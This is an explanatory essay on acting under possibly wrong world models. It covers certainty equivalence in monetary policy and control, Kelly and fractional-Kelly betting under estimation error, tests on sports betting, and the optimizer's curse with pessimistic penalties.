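# Overcommitting and undercommitting when an agent's world model may be wrong

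## What does it mean to act at full strength on a model that may be wrong?

Decision-making under model uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act when its model of the world may be wrong. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a committee, a robot or a program that trades shares. It must decide which action is best according to its estimates, and also how far to rely on those estimates.

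Central banks face this problem. In August 2018, unemployment in the United States was 3.9 percent, well below estimates of its "natural" rate, roughly the level an economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. Standard theory recommends raising interest rates when unemployment is below the natural rate. But economists can only infer that rate, and many had lowered their estimates by about a percentage point over the preceding years. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Jerome Powell (2018), then chair of the Federal Reserve, named two errors that his committee was trying to avoid: moving too fast and cutting an expansion short, or moving too slowly and letting the economy overheat.

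An agent's *world model* is its set of estimates of how the world works and what each action will bring. The committee's world model consists of its estimates of where the natural rate lies, how inflation responds to unemployment, and what a higher interest rate does to both. Suppose these estimates imply raising the interest rate by one percentage point. The *default* is the action or habit the agent falls back on when it does not trust its estimates, which here is leaving the interest rate alone. *Commitment* is how strongly the agent acts on its estimates. A committee that keeps to the default has a commitment of zero, one that raises the interest rate by half a point acts at half strength, and one that raises it by the whole point acts at full strength.

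Whether a commitment is too much or too little depends on the truth. Suppose a committee makes the full one-point rise its estimates call for. If half a point would have been best, the committee *overcommitted*, meaning it acted more strongly than was best given the truth. If a point and a half would have been best, it *undercommitted*, even though it did everything its estimates called for. Acting at half strength can also be too much, as when the truth warrants a rise of only a quarter of a point.

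*Regret* measures a mistake as the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. If harm equals the square of the miss, a rise that is half a point too large or too small has a regret of 0.25 in the committee's units of harm.

Regret is hard to measure because it depends on how an untried choice would have turned out. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's regret into a part due to its decision rule and a part due to its world model. It proves that an observer who only watches the agent act, for however long, cannot in general separate the two, since the missing facts may concern actions the agent never took. The world model's part can be negative, because a wrong model sometimes makes up for a poor decision rule by accident.

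The same terms apply to artificial agents. Zhu and colleagues use "learned world model" to mean a predictor that takes a proposed course of action and forecasts what will follow, as images, text or an internal code. Many agents have no separate predictor, but the same question applies to them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a procedure for recovering a world model from an agent. In its experiments, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer-horizon goals.

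Researchers usually describe such an agent's environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward at each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may assign probabilities to several actions. Sometimes the agent cannot experiment and has only a *dataset*, a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of medicine and education, where patients and students would bear the consequences of trial and error. An earlier policy, such as a hospital's usual practice, produced the record, and copying that policy is a natural default.

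### Acting as if the estimates were true

To act at full strength on a model is to form the best estimate, treat it as exact, and do whatever would be best if it were. An older name for this rule is *certainty equivalence*. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) credit the term to Herbert Simon in 1956 and a similar result to Henri Theil two years earlier.

The rule sounds reckless, and yet there is an important case in which no other rule does better. Let *a* be the rise that the committee chooses, *W* the rise that would turn out best, and *w* the average of *W* over everything the committee thinks possible. If harm grows with the square of the miss, the expected harm splits in two:

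E[(a − W)²] = (a − w)² + Var(W)

The variance term measures how unsure the committee is and does not depend on *a*, so the committee does best by setting *a* equal to *w*. A very unsure committee and a nearly certain one should therefore raise the rate by the same amount if their averages are the same.

The result extends to decisions over many steps if costs are quadratic and the system responds linearly. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* explains that one can then optimise and forecast separately, by working out the best rule as though the future were known and then inserting the best forecasts. In the lecture's numerical example, the best rule stays the same as the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, while the expected cost grows in proportion to the variance.

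In that example the agent knows what its own actions do and is unsure only about outside shocks. An agent that has fitted its world model to data may be wrong about its actions as well. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied this harder problem, again with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They proved that when the estimation error is small enough, the extra cost of certainty-equivalent control, which treats the fitted model as the truth, grows at most with the square of that error. The bound for an earlier controller, built to tolerate model error, grows in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore cuts the first bound to a quarter and the second to a half. However, the certainty-equivalent controller needs much better estimates than the robust one before it is guaranteed to keep the system stable, and Mania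 and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. The cost comparison is between upper bounds, which need not match actual losses, but earlier experiments had shown the same pattern.

For MDPs with a modest number of states, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) similarly concludes that certainty equivalence needs about as few observations as any method could. Its argument assumes that the agent has tried every action in every state equally often, which is far from true in a record of a hospital's usual practice.

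Outside these cases the rule can do badly. *Certainty equivalence* shows that if the loss is the distance between the action and the truth, rather than its square, acting on the average gives an expected loss of at most three times the achievable minimum, and that this bound is tight. In a version of its example, the truth is −1 with probability 99 percent and 99 with probability 1 percent, and the only available actions are −1 and +1. The average is 0, a value that never occurs, so both actions look equally good to an agent that works from the average alone. But the expected loss is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing +1.

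An agent that acts at full strength on its model will also never sacrifice anything to learn more. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* that when an agent can observe the true state by accepting a penalty, a certainty-equivalent policy never does so, because it treats its estimate as the truth.

Certainty equivalence is still the natural place to start, because it gives a definite answer even if we don't know how far the agent distrusts its estimates. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech by the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Jefferson (2024) describes how the economist William Brainard used it in 1967. Brainard computed the best policy for a world without uncertainty and then adjusted it for uncertainty. On this approach, the agent needs a reason to act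 with either less or more than full strength. Jefferson cites research in which the best response to uncertainty is stronger than the certainty-equivalent policy.

### Which option, and how strongly

An agent with a world model chooses which option to take, such as raising or cutting the interest rate, and how strongly to act on it. These two choices are easy to confuse. A bettor, for example, picks a horse and then decides how much to stake on it.

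Errors in an agent's value estimates affect its choice of action and the size of its commitment differently. If an error adds the same amount to the estimated value of every alternative to the default, their ranking doesn't change, so an agent choosing among them picks the same one. But they all look better relative to the default, so an agent that sizes its commitment by the estimated advantage will go further. An error can also change which action the agent picks while barely changing how far it commits. Zhu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small error in a world model can swap the order of two nearly tied actions, while a large error about something irrelevant to the decision may change nothing.

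*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the real environment gives the opposite order. It proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The definition ignores the size of the difference between policies, so swapping two of almost equal value counts as exploitation even though the agent loses almost no value. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much an agent loses by trusting its model. Separately, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*.

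Many decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a surgeon operates. Commitment then shows in how large an estimated advantage the surgeon requires before leaving the default. An artificial agent can also randomise between the default and the alternative. Zhu and colleagues tested full-strength commitment on three benchmarks in which language models call software tools. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, working alone with the same model always following its world model. Always following the world model lowered the success rate from 69 to 23 percent on one benchmark (BFCL v4), but raised it from 65 to 67 percent and from 56 to 63 percent on the other two.

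### Noise, bias and misspecification

"The model may be wrong" covers several different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Random noise* is the scatter that comes from limited data. The published unemployment rate is based on a survey of households, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure. The *standard error* measures this scatter, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true figure that sampling alone would produce, and it shrinks with more data.

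*Systematic bias* is error that consistently leans the same way. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it, and an estimate with a small standard error can still be biased. In Powell's example, policymakers from 1965 to the early 1980s estimated the natural rate of unemployment to be well below where economists now place it. The labour market looked slack when for most of that time it was tight, and inflation rose into double digits.

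*Misspecification* occurs when the truth is not among the hypotheses that an agent considers. Jefferson recalls that in the 1960s researchers widely believed in a lasting trade-off, in which a government could keep unemployment low indefinitely by accepting somewhat higher inflation. A committee whose models all contained that trade-off could have estimated its terms more and more precisely, but it would not have discovered that the trade-off did not exist. An agent's *posterior* is the set of probabilities that it assigns to its hypotheses after seeing the data. These must add up to one, so a hypothesis that the agent never listed gets no probability, whatever the data are.

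The survey *Reinforcement Learning* warned that if an agent learns a model once and then acts on it for good, a change in the environment can make the model wrong and the policy poor without anybody noticing. Even so, Hansen and Sargent show in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that an agent that fears misspecification can still act at full strength when its objective is quadratic and the dynamics are linear. It builds caution into its forecasts and leaves the optimising step unchanged.

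In practice the labels overlap. The low estimates of the natural rate were biased, possibly partly because the model of inflation was misspecified. When an agent's forecasts fail, it often cannot tell which problem it has.

### The claim

The claim examined here is that overcommitting usually does more harm than undercommitting by a comparable margin. Versions of it appear in largely unrelated fields. Powell endorses Brainard's principle that a policymaker unsure of an action's effects should move conservatively, and he compares this to starting an unfamiliar medicine at a smaller dose. In machine learning, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) argue in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that overestimating a policy's value does more damage than underestimating it. They call methods that take a dataset at face value "naïve" and give certainty equivalence as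 an example. Their claim is about errors in estimates, while Powell's is about the size of a response, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Powell also points out that estimates of the natural rate were too low in the 1970s and too high in the late 1990s. In the late 1990s the estimates seemed to call for higher interest rates, but Alan Greenspan, then the chair, persuaded the committee to keep waiting, and inflation fell. In Powell's view, the danger both times was relying on the estimates too heavily. These episodes are suggestive, but there are only two of them, and Powell chose them while defending a gradual course as chair. He adds that doing too little can be the worse mistake, for example when a financial crisis threatens.

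The claim is far from obvious, because an estimate can be too low as easily as too high. Suppose the committee's estimates again imply a rise of one point, but the best rise is equally likely to be half a point or a point and a half. Harm again grows with the square of the miss.

| Rise chosen | Regret if 0.5 is best | Regret if 1.5 is best | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
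| 0.5 (half strength) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (full strength) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 (beyond full strength) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Acting at full strength gives the lowest average regret. Holding back by half a point doubles the regret, and so does going half a point too far. The committee gains nothing from caution, even though it is very unsure of its estimate. If overcommitting is usually the worse mistake, the reason must be something this example leaves out.

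## How much does a bettor lose by staking too much or too little?

Betting can help show what the interest-rate example leaves out, because we can calculate how much a bettor loses by staking too much or too little. A bettor's default is to stake nothing, and the first step is to work out how large a full-strength stake would be.

### The Kelly stake

Suppose a bettor can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The bet pays even money, so a dollar staked on heads either wins a dollar or loses it. On average the bettor gains 20 cents per dollar staked, which is called the bettor's *edge*.

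A bettor who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything every time. After ten such bets the expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, but all of it comes from a 0.6 percent chance of ten straight wins, which would multiply wealth by 1,024. In every other case the bettor has nothing left. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, points out that minimizing the chance of ruin is also unattractive, because it requires making the smallest bets allowed, which gain very little.

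John Kelly proposed a goal between these two in 1956, which is to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose the bettor stakes the same fraction *f* of current wealth each time, on a bet that wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *b* dollars per dollar staked. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *bf*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. When wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds, so over many bets the average growth of log wealth per bet settles at

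g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

where log is the natural logarithm. Growth is greatest where the slope of this curve is zero:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Solving for *f* gives the *Kelly stake*:

f* = p − (1 − p)/b

At even money, *b* is 1 and the Kelly stake is 2*p* − 1, which equals the edge. For the 60 percent coin, that is 20 percent of wealth. A bet at 3-to-1 odds on a horse with a 30 percent chance of winning has the same edge of 20 cents per dollar staked, but its Kelly stake is only 6.7 percent of wealth because the bettor has to survive longer losing runs.

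The table shows log growth per bet on the coin for several stakes. The last column gives the final wealth of a bettor who starts with $100 and wins exactly 60 of 100 bets.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 0.0201 | $749 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | $437 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | $78 |
| 50% | −0.0340 | $3 |

Growth falls to zero at a stake of just under 39 percent. Above that, the bettor's wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

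### Too much and too little

The stakes of 10 and 30 percent miss the Kelly stake by the same distance, in opposite directions, and they give almost the same growth. This is no accident. When the edge is small, growth is close to *mf* − *s*²*f*²/2, where *m* is the average return per dollar staked and *s*² is its variance. The Kelly stake is then *m*/*s*², and a bettor who stakes *c* times that amount earns this share of the maximum growth:

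2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

The bettor's regret, as a share of the maximum growth, is therefore (1 − *c*)², the same squared miss as in the interest-rate example. Staking half a Kelly stake too little or too much loses a quarter of the maximum growth. Since the curve is symmetric around *c* = 1, any asymmetry between the two mistakes must come from something other than this curve.

Doubling the Kelly stake eliminates growth, while halving it reduces growth by only a quarter. Overbetting looks worse here partly because the comparison uses ratios. The doubled stake is too large by a full Kelly stake, while the halved one is too small by only half of one. The comparison is therefore fair only if a bettor's errors are ratios, as they sometimes are. For example, a bettor whose estimate of the edge is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it will stake too much on average, because the average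 of 2 and ½ is 1.25.

A bettor who backs the right side and stakes too little loses at most the growth that was on offer, because the stake can't go below zero. The loss from staking too much has no such limit. At three times the Kelly stake, wealth shrinks three times as fast as it would have grown at the Kelly stake.

When two stakes give the same growth, the larger one is riskier. The standard deviation of log wealth rises roughly in proportion to the stake, so one and a half times the Kelly stake has about nine times the variance of half the Kelly stake. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, prove more generally that variance keeps rising with the stake while growth rises and then falls. Their exact formula gives a variance ratio of about 9.5 for the 60 percent coin.

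Thorp gives the chance of ever falling to a share *x* of the starting wealth as *x* raised to the power 2/*c* − 1, where *c* is the stake divided by the Kelly stake. The chance of ever losing half the starting wealth is 1 in 8 at half the Kelly stake and 1 in 2 at the full stake. At one and a half times the Kelly stake, where growth is the same as at half, it is 79 percent. This risk matters even to bettors who care only about growth, because Thorp observes that after a large fall they generally quit or can no longer afford the minimum bet, so they never reach the long run.

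The symmetry between overstaking and understaking weakens when the edge is large. For a coin that wins 75 percent of the time, the Kelly stake is half of the bettor's wealth. Betting half that stake keeps 73 percent of the maximum growth, whereas betting one and a half times that stake keeps only 56 percent. Doubling the Kelly stake means betting everything, so the first loss ruins the bettor.

### Staking on an estimated edge

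So far the bettor has known the true probability of winning. Sports bettors and investors have to estimate it, and the usual way to allow for error is *fractional Kelly*, which means staking a fixed fraction *k* of the Kelly stake that the estimate implies (*k* = ½ is half Kelly). This fraction is the bettor's commitment. The bettor can't directly set *c*, the ratio of the actual stake to the true Kelly stake, because it also depends on the error in the estimate.

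Suppose the estimate of the edge is unbiased and its standard error is ν times the true edge. Then *c* has an average of *k* and a standard deviation of *k*ν, so the average of *c*² is *k*² + *k*²ν². Putting these averages into 2*c* − *c*² gives the expected share of the maximum growth:

2k − k²(1 + ν²)

This is greatest at

k = 1/(1 + ν²)

If ν = 1, the typical error is as large as the edge. On average, full Kelly then produces no growth, even though the edge is real and the estimate is unbiased, while half Kelly produces half of the maximum growth.

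| Standard error as a share of the true edge (ν) | Best fraction k | Growth at the best fraction | Growth at half Kelly | Growth at full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 94% | 73% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 20% | −25% | −300% |

Errors in both directions are equally common here, yet the bettor does best by staking less than full Kelly, because a smaller fraction also scales down the errors. With ν = 1, the growth lost to errors at full Kelly equals the whole of the maximum growth. Cutting the stake by a tenth removes 19 percent of that loss, and gives up only 1 percent of the maximum growth through staking too little on average. A small enough cut from full Kelly therefore gives up almost no growth, and brings a net gain whenever there is any error at all. But half Kelly beats full Kelly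 only if the standard error exceeds about 58 percent of the true edge.

The interest-rate committee had no such reason to hold back, because its estimate was fixed and only the true value varied around it. The bettor's average instead covers all the estimates that the data might have produced for one true edge. The stake rises and falls with the estimate, and this variation reduces growth.

Variation in the true probability of winning, *p*, does not change the average growth rate from a fixed stake, because *g*(*f*) is a straight line in *p* and so depends only on the average of *p*. *Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) describes simulations of an even-money bet whose chance of winning varied around 70 percent. The best fixed stake fell only from 40 percent of wealth to 38 percent when the standard deviation of that chance was 5 percentage points, and to 36 percent when it was 20 points.

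*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) explains that staking the best fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate is the same as staking full Kelly on a Bayesian estimate. A bettor who has already allowed for error in the estimate should therefore not also reduce the stake to a fraction of Kelly.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the same problem without assuming that the edge is small. They multiplied the Kelly stake by a shrinkage factor and chose the factor that maximizes expected log growth over the distribution of possible estimates. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, works through their example of an even-money bet with a true win probability of 0.7. The best factor is about one half when the estimated probability has a standard deviation of 0.2, and close to one when the standard deviation is 0.05. The simple formula gives almost the same answers. The true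 edge is 0.4, and an error in the probability produces twice that error in the edge, so ν is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Baker and McHale also proved that some shrinkage is always best in their model, whatever the shape of the distribution. Morse notes that this requires the bettor to be able to bet on either side. If errors follow a normal distribution and ν = 1, the estimate favours the wrong side 16 percent of the time, and a bettor who can't take that side skips those bets. Shrinking the stake still helps this bettor, but less. By the small-edge approximation, full Kelly earns 24 percent of the maximum growth instead of nothing, and the best fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

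Baker and McHale found that their shrunken stakes did better than the raw Kelly stake, both in a simulation and in an analysis of tennis betting. *Modified Kelly Criteria* also arrives at smaller stakes in every case it covers, though the size of the reduction varies widely with the loss function.

In practice, the bettor doesn't know the true edge, on which ν depends. *Never Go Full Kelly* presents a rule of thumb from Baker and McHale's work that has the same form as the formula above, with the edge divided by its standard deviation in place of 1/ν. The bettor has to use the estimated edge. If that estimate is too high, ν will look too small, and the correction will be weakest when the bettor needs it most. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) still describes the losses from estimation error as an open problem.

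### Thorp's case for half Kelly

Thorp gives a different reason for staking less. He considers a bettor who has a single estimate of the edge, when the true edge is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that estimate. The table shows the resulting growth as a multiple of the growth the bettor expects from full Kelly.

| Stake | True edge is half the estimate | Estimate is right | True edge is 1.5 times the estimate |
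|---|---|---|---|
| Half Kelly | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Full Kelly | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 times Kelly | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

If the three cases were equally likely, full Kelly would have the highest average growth, at 1 compared with 0.75 for either of the other stakes, so the table alone doesn't support half Kelly. Thorp's argument depends on his claim that the first column is more likely than the last. In the stock market, he writes, a forecast of unusually high returns is more likely to be too high than too low. A system may have worked on past data only because someone tested many systems and picked the best, and a system that does work attracts other investors, who compete the profit away. Even in blackjack, where players can calculate the odds, they get tired and make mistakes.

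He concludes that a stake between half and full Kelly protects against zero or negative growth and probably reduces the growth rate by no more than a quarter. In his experience, most people strongly prefer the greater safety of half Kelly. This is the judgement of an unusually successful practitioner, but he doesn't measure how large the overestimates are, and the right fraction depends on their size.

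An edge can also look larger than it is because the bettor has left out a rare disaster. *Why fractional Kelly?* gives the example of a stock with a 60 percent chance of rising by a quarter and a 40 percent chance of falling by a quarter. The Kelly stake is 80 percent of wealth. Adding a 2 percent chance that the stock becomes worthless roughly halves the best stake, to about 39 percent in the simulation. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) gives cases where the theoretical distribution instead leads to stakes that are too small.

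Warren Buffett and George Soros invest in a way that resembles full Kelly, according to Ziemba, a finance scholar who also warns that errors in estimated returns can bankrupt Kelly bettors. Both investors have had many losing months and ended up very rich. Their example shows that full Kelly can work for investors with a large edge, but not how often it does, because investors who tried the same and went broke are less famous.

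### Tests on races and matches

In *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) compared betting strategies on 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American basketball games and 32,000 football matches, using a statistical model's forecasts and the odds on offer for each sport. They split the data into two parts and used the first to choose the Kelly fraction with the highest median final wealth among those that kept the risk of a substantial loss low. They then tested that fraction on the second part in 1,000 runs, each with the games in a new order and a random tenth left out. They counted a bettor as ruined if the bettor's wealth ever fell below 0.01 percent of its starting value.

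The results below give final wealth as a multiple of the starting sum. Fractional Kelly ruined nobody in any of the three sports.

| Sport | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the market | Full Kelly, median wealth | Full Kelly, runs ruined | Fractional Kelly, median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | 51.2% | 50.3% | 4.11 | 0.6% | 3.39 |
| Basketball | 68% | 70% | 0.000009 | 100% | 2.40 |
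| Football | 52.3% | 53.7% | 0.000000002 | 100% | 10.05 |

In horse racing, where the model was slightly better than the market, staking less lowered the median final wealth by about a sixth. In basketball and football, the model was slightly worse than the market, and full Kelly lost practically everything. The asymmetry is starkest here, but the two results don't come from errors of equal size. A model that is less accurate than the odds will often indicate an edge where there is none, so full Kelly in basketball and football was probably far above the true Kelly stake. The 1,000 runs also reuse the same games, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would be.

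Morse shows that staking a fraction *k* of Kelly is the same as staking full Kelly on a weighted average of one's own probability and the bookmaker's, with weight *k* on one's own. A model that forecasts less well than the market can still improve this average if its mistakes differ from the bookmaker's. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that an inferior model can be profitable for this kind of reason. But if the bettor has picked the wrong side of a bet, staking less only reduces the expected loss.

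Fractional Kelly could still lead to large losses. At the lowest point of the worst football run, the bettor had 3 percent of the starting wealth left. Uhrín and colleagues had also tuned the fraction to each sport rather than adopting half Kelly as a rule.

Half Kelly did worse than full Kelly in a study where the errors were smaller. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, simulated four kinds of race, with between 2 and 30 horses and 2,500 trials each. He scored every strategy by its expected log growth under the true probabilities, which removes the luck of individual races. Total growth over all the trials was 27.5 for a bettor who knew the true probabilities. A bettor using the estimates reached 18.1 with full Kelly and 13.3 with half Kelly, so estimation error reduced full Kelly's growth by about a third, and half Kelly reduced growth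 further.

The most successful method was mildly cautious. It averaged the win probabilities over the uncertainty in the model and avoided bets that had too high a chance of negative expected growth. It reached 18.5, about 2 percent more than full Kelly. A much more cautious method, which maximised the growth that the bettor could count on with 90 percent probability, reached 12.2, about a third less than full Kelly.

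Metel's design helps explain why full Kelly did so well. He drew the true values at random around the estimates, as in the committee's problem, whereas Baker and McHale let the estimates vary around the truth. The estimation errors were also modest, since every estimated coefficient in his model was at least about two standard errors from zero. Half Kelly's growth was 73 percent of full Kelly's, close to the 75 percent expected if the estimates were exactly right.

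In an earlier version of the paper, Metel took 6,000 real races run at Tokyo Racecourse from 2002 to 2016, split them at random into five groups of 1,200, and simulated betting on each group with a starting wealth of 500. Average final wealth was 1,038 for full Kelly and 743 for half Kelly. Metel seems to have fitted the forecasting model to the same races used for betting, which would make the estimates more accurate than they would be for new races and so favour full Kelly. The averages also come from only five groups of races at one racecourse, so luck could have affected them a good deal.

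The best result in Tokyo, 1,244, came from a method that planned for win probabilities less favourable than the estimates. It staked 15 percent less money in total than full Kelly because it bet on fewer races, about 250 per group compared with 493, although its average bet was two thirds larger. This pattern fits Metel's explanation of why unbiased errors fail to cancel out, which is that bettors stake more on horses whose chances they have overestimated, because those horses look like better bets than they are.

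## Why do the options that look best tend to be overestimated?

Metel's bettors staked more on horses whose chances they had overestimated. Something similar happens whenever an agent picks the option with the highest estimate. An option is more likely to come out on top if its estimate happens to be too high, so the winner's estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate was unbiased before the agent chose. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

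### The size of the overestimate

Suppose that n options are all worth exactly 0, and that the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of n random draws. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below v, the probability that all n do is F(v)^n. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses this to derive the average value of the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten options, and the same formula gives the last two rows.

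| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 1,000 only about doubles it. It is also proportional to the standard error of the estimates, so halving that error halves the overestimate.

The effect doesn't depend on the options being equally good or on the errors being normal. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as its estimate of the truly best option. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The agent therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Since its estimate of the best option is right on average, it can't underestimate the chosen option on average.

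The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values, again with noise of 1. Their original figures were too low because of a simulation error, which they corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007). With a gap of 1, the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates its pick by 0.54 on average. With a gap of 3, it picks the best option 98 percent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

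The curse is also weaker when the estimates share the same error. Suppose an oil company compares several ways of developing a field, and every estimate relies on the same figure for the amount of oil in the ground. If that figure is too high, all the plans look better than they are, but none gains an advantage over the others. The company may still badly overestimate the value of its plan, but because of the shared figure rather than because it picked the plan that looked best.

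An agent can also run into the optimizer's curse without comparing a list of options. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias when an agent tunes a decision to a dataset and then judges it by its results on that dataset. The paper relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning. Thorp warned about one example, betting systems chosen for their past results.

### A disappointing choice can still be the right one

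If ten options are all worth 0, the agent overestimates its pick by 1.54 on average, but its regret is zero because nothing better was available. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the agent expects too much from its decision, but the decision itself may be fine.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, work out how the overestimate and the regret are related. They study experiments in which a company tries several versions of something and adopts the one that does best. By simple algebra,

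overestimate of the winner = regret + (winner's estimate − true value of the best option)

A company can therefore greatly overestimate the winning version and still have no regret. In simulations, several statistical corrections reduced the overestimate, but the uncorrected averages did best at minimising regret. Regret depends only on which version the company adopts, and the uncorrected averages use all of the data to choose it. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, which may leave the company unable to tell whether the winner beats its current version.

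Overestimation therefore does harm only when it makes the agent choose a worse option or act too strongly on the option it has chosen.

### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on how much an agent can lose by choosing the wrong option. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) the agent's estimate of it. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Their Theorem 1 states that

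f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The left side is the agent's regret. On the right, the first square bracket is how much worse option x is than the best one, and the second is how far the agent underestimates x. We take the minimum of their sum over all options, so this part is small if there is at least one good option that the agent doesn't badly underestimate. The last term is the largest overestimate of any option.

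The agent picked x̂ because no other option had a higher estimate, so f̂(x̂) is at least f̂(x) for every x. The true value f(x̂) is below f̂(x̂) by at most the largest overestimate. So f(x̂) is at least f̂(x) minus the largest overestimate, and subtracting both sides from f(x*) gives the theorem.

Suppose the best option is worth 10 and the second best is worth 9. If the agent thinks the best option is worthless but values the others correctly, it takes the second best and loses only 1. If it values a worthless option at 12, it takes that option and loses 10, even if it values every other option correctly. Underestimates would lead to a choice this bad only if they affected every good option.

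This asymmetry exists even if errors are equally common in both directions, but it depends on how many options there are. If there are only two, underestimating the better one does as much harm as overestimating the worse one by the same amount. As the number of bad options grows, so does the chance that the agent greatly overestimates at least one of them. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks usually have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and that most policies are poorly measured. That seems plausible for a robot with millions of possible policies, but less so for a committee choosing between three interest rates.

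The theorem gives an upper limit on regret, and the actual regret can be much smaller. If the agent correctly values the best option at 10 but values a worthless one at 8, the limit is 8, even though the agent still picks the best option and loses nothing.

### A hundred poorly measured options

Suppose an agent has one option worth 1, which it has measured often enough to know its value almost exactly. It also has a hundred options worth 0, each measured with noise of standard deviation 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it will pick a worthless one whenever any of the hundred estimates exceeds 1. Each has a 16 percent chance of exceeding 1, and all hundred stay below 1 only about once in 32 million tries. The agent therefore almost always picks a worthless option, and it estimates that option's value at about 2.5 on average.

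One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the standard error from each estimate before comparing the options. The good option's estimate stays near 1 because its standard error is close to zero, while the other estimates all fall.

| Amount subtracted | Chance of picking the good option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | practically 0 |
| 1 standard error | 10% |
| 2 standard errors | 87% |
| 3 standard errors | 99.7% |

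After the agent subtracts three standard errors, a worthless option wins only if its original estimate was above 4. In terms of the theorem, the penalty nearly always removes most or all of the largest overestimate, and it doesn't make the agent underestimate the one good option. A small penalty helps little here, because the largest of a hundred errors is usually much greater than one standard error.

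Buckman and colleagues give a similar example with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of either 0 or 1. The first action succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. The others succeed 1 percent of the time, and the agent has tried each of them once. At least one of these poor actions will almost certainly have a perfect record because it succeeded on its only trial, while the good action will almost certainly have failed at least once. They admit that the example may seem contrived, but consider it a fair analogy for learning from a record of expert behaviour, which contains plenty of data about a few similar policies and hardly any about the rest.

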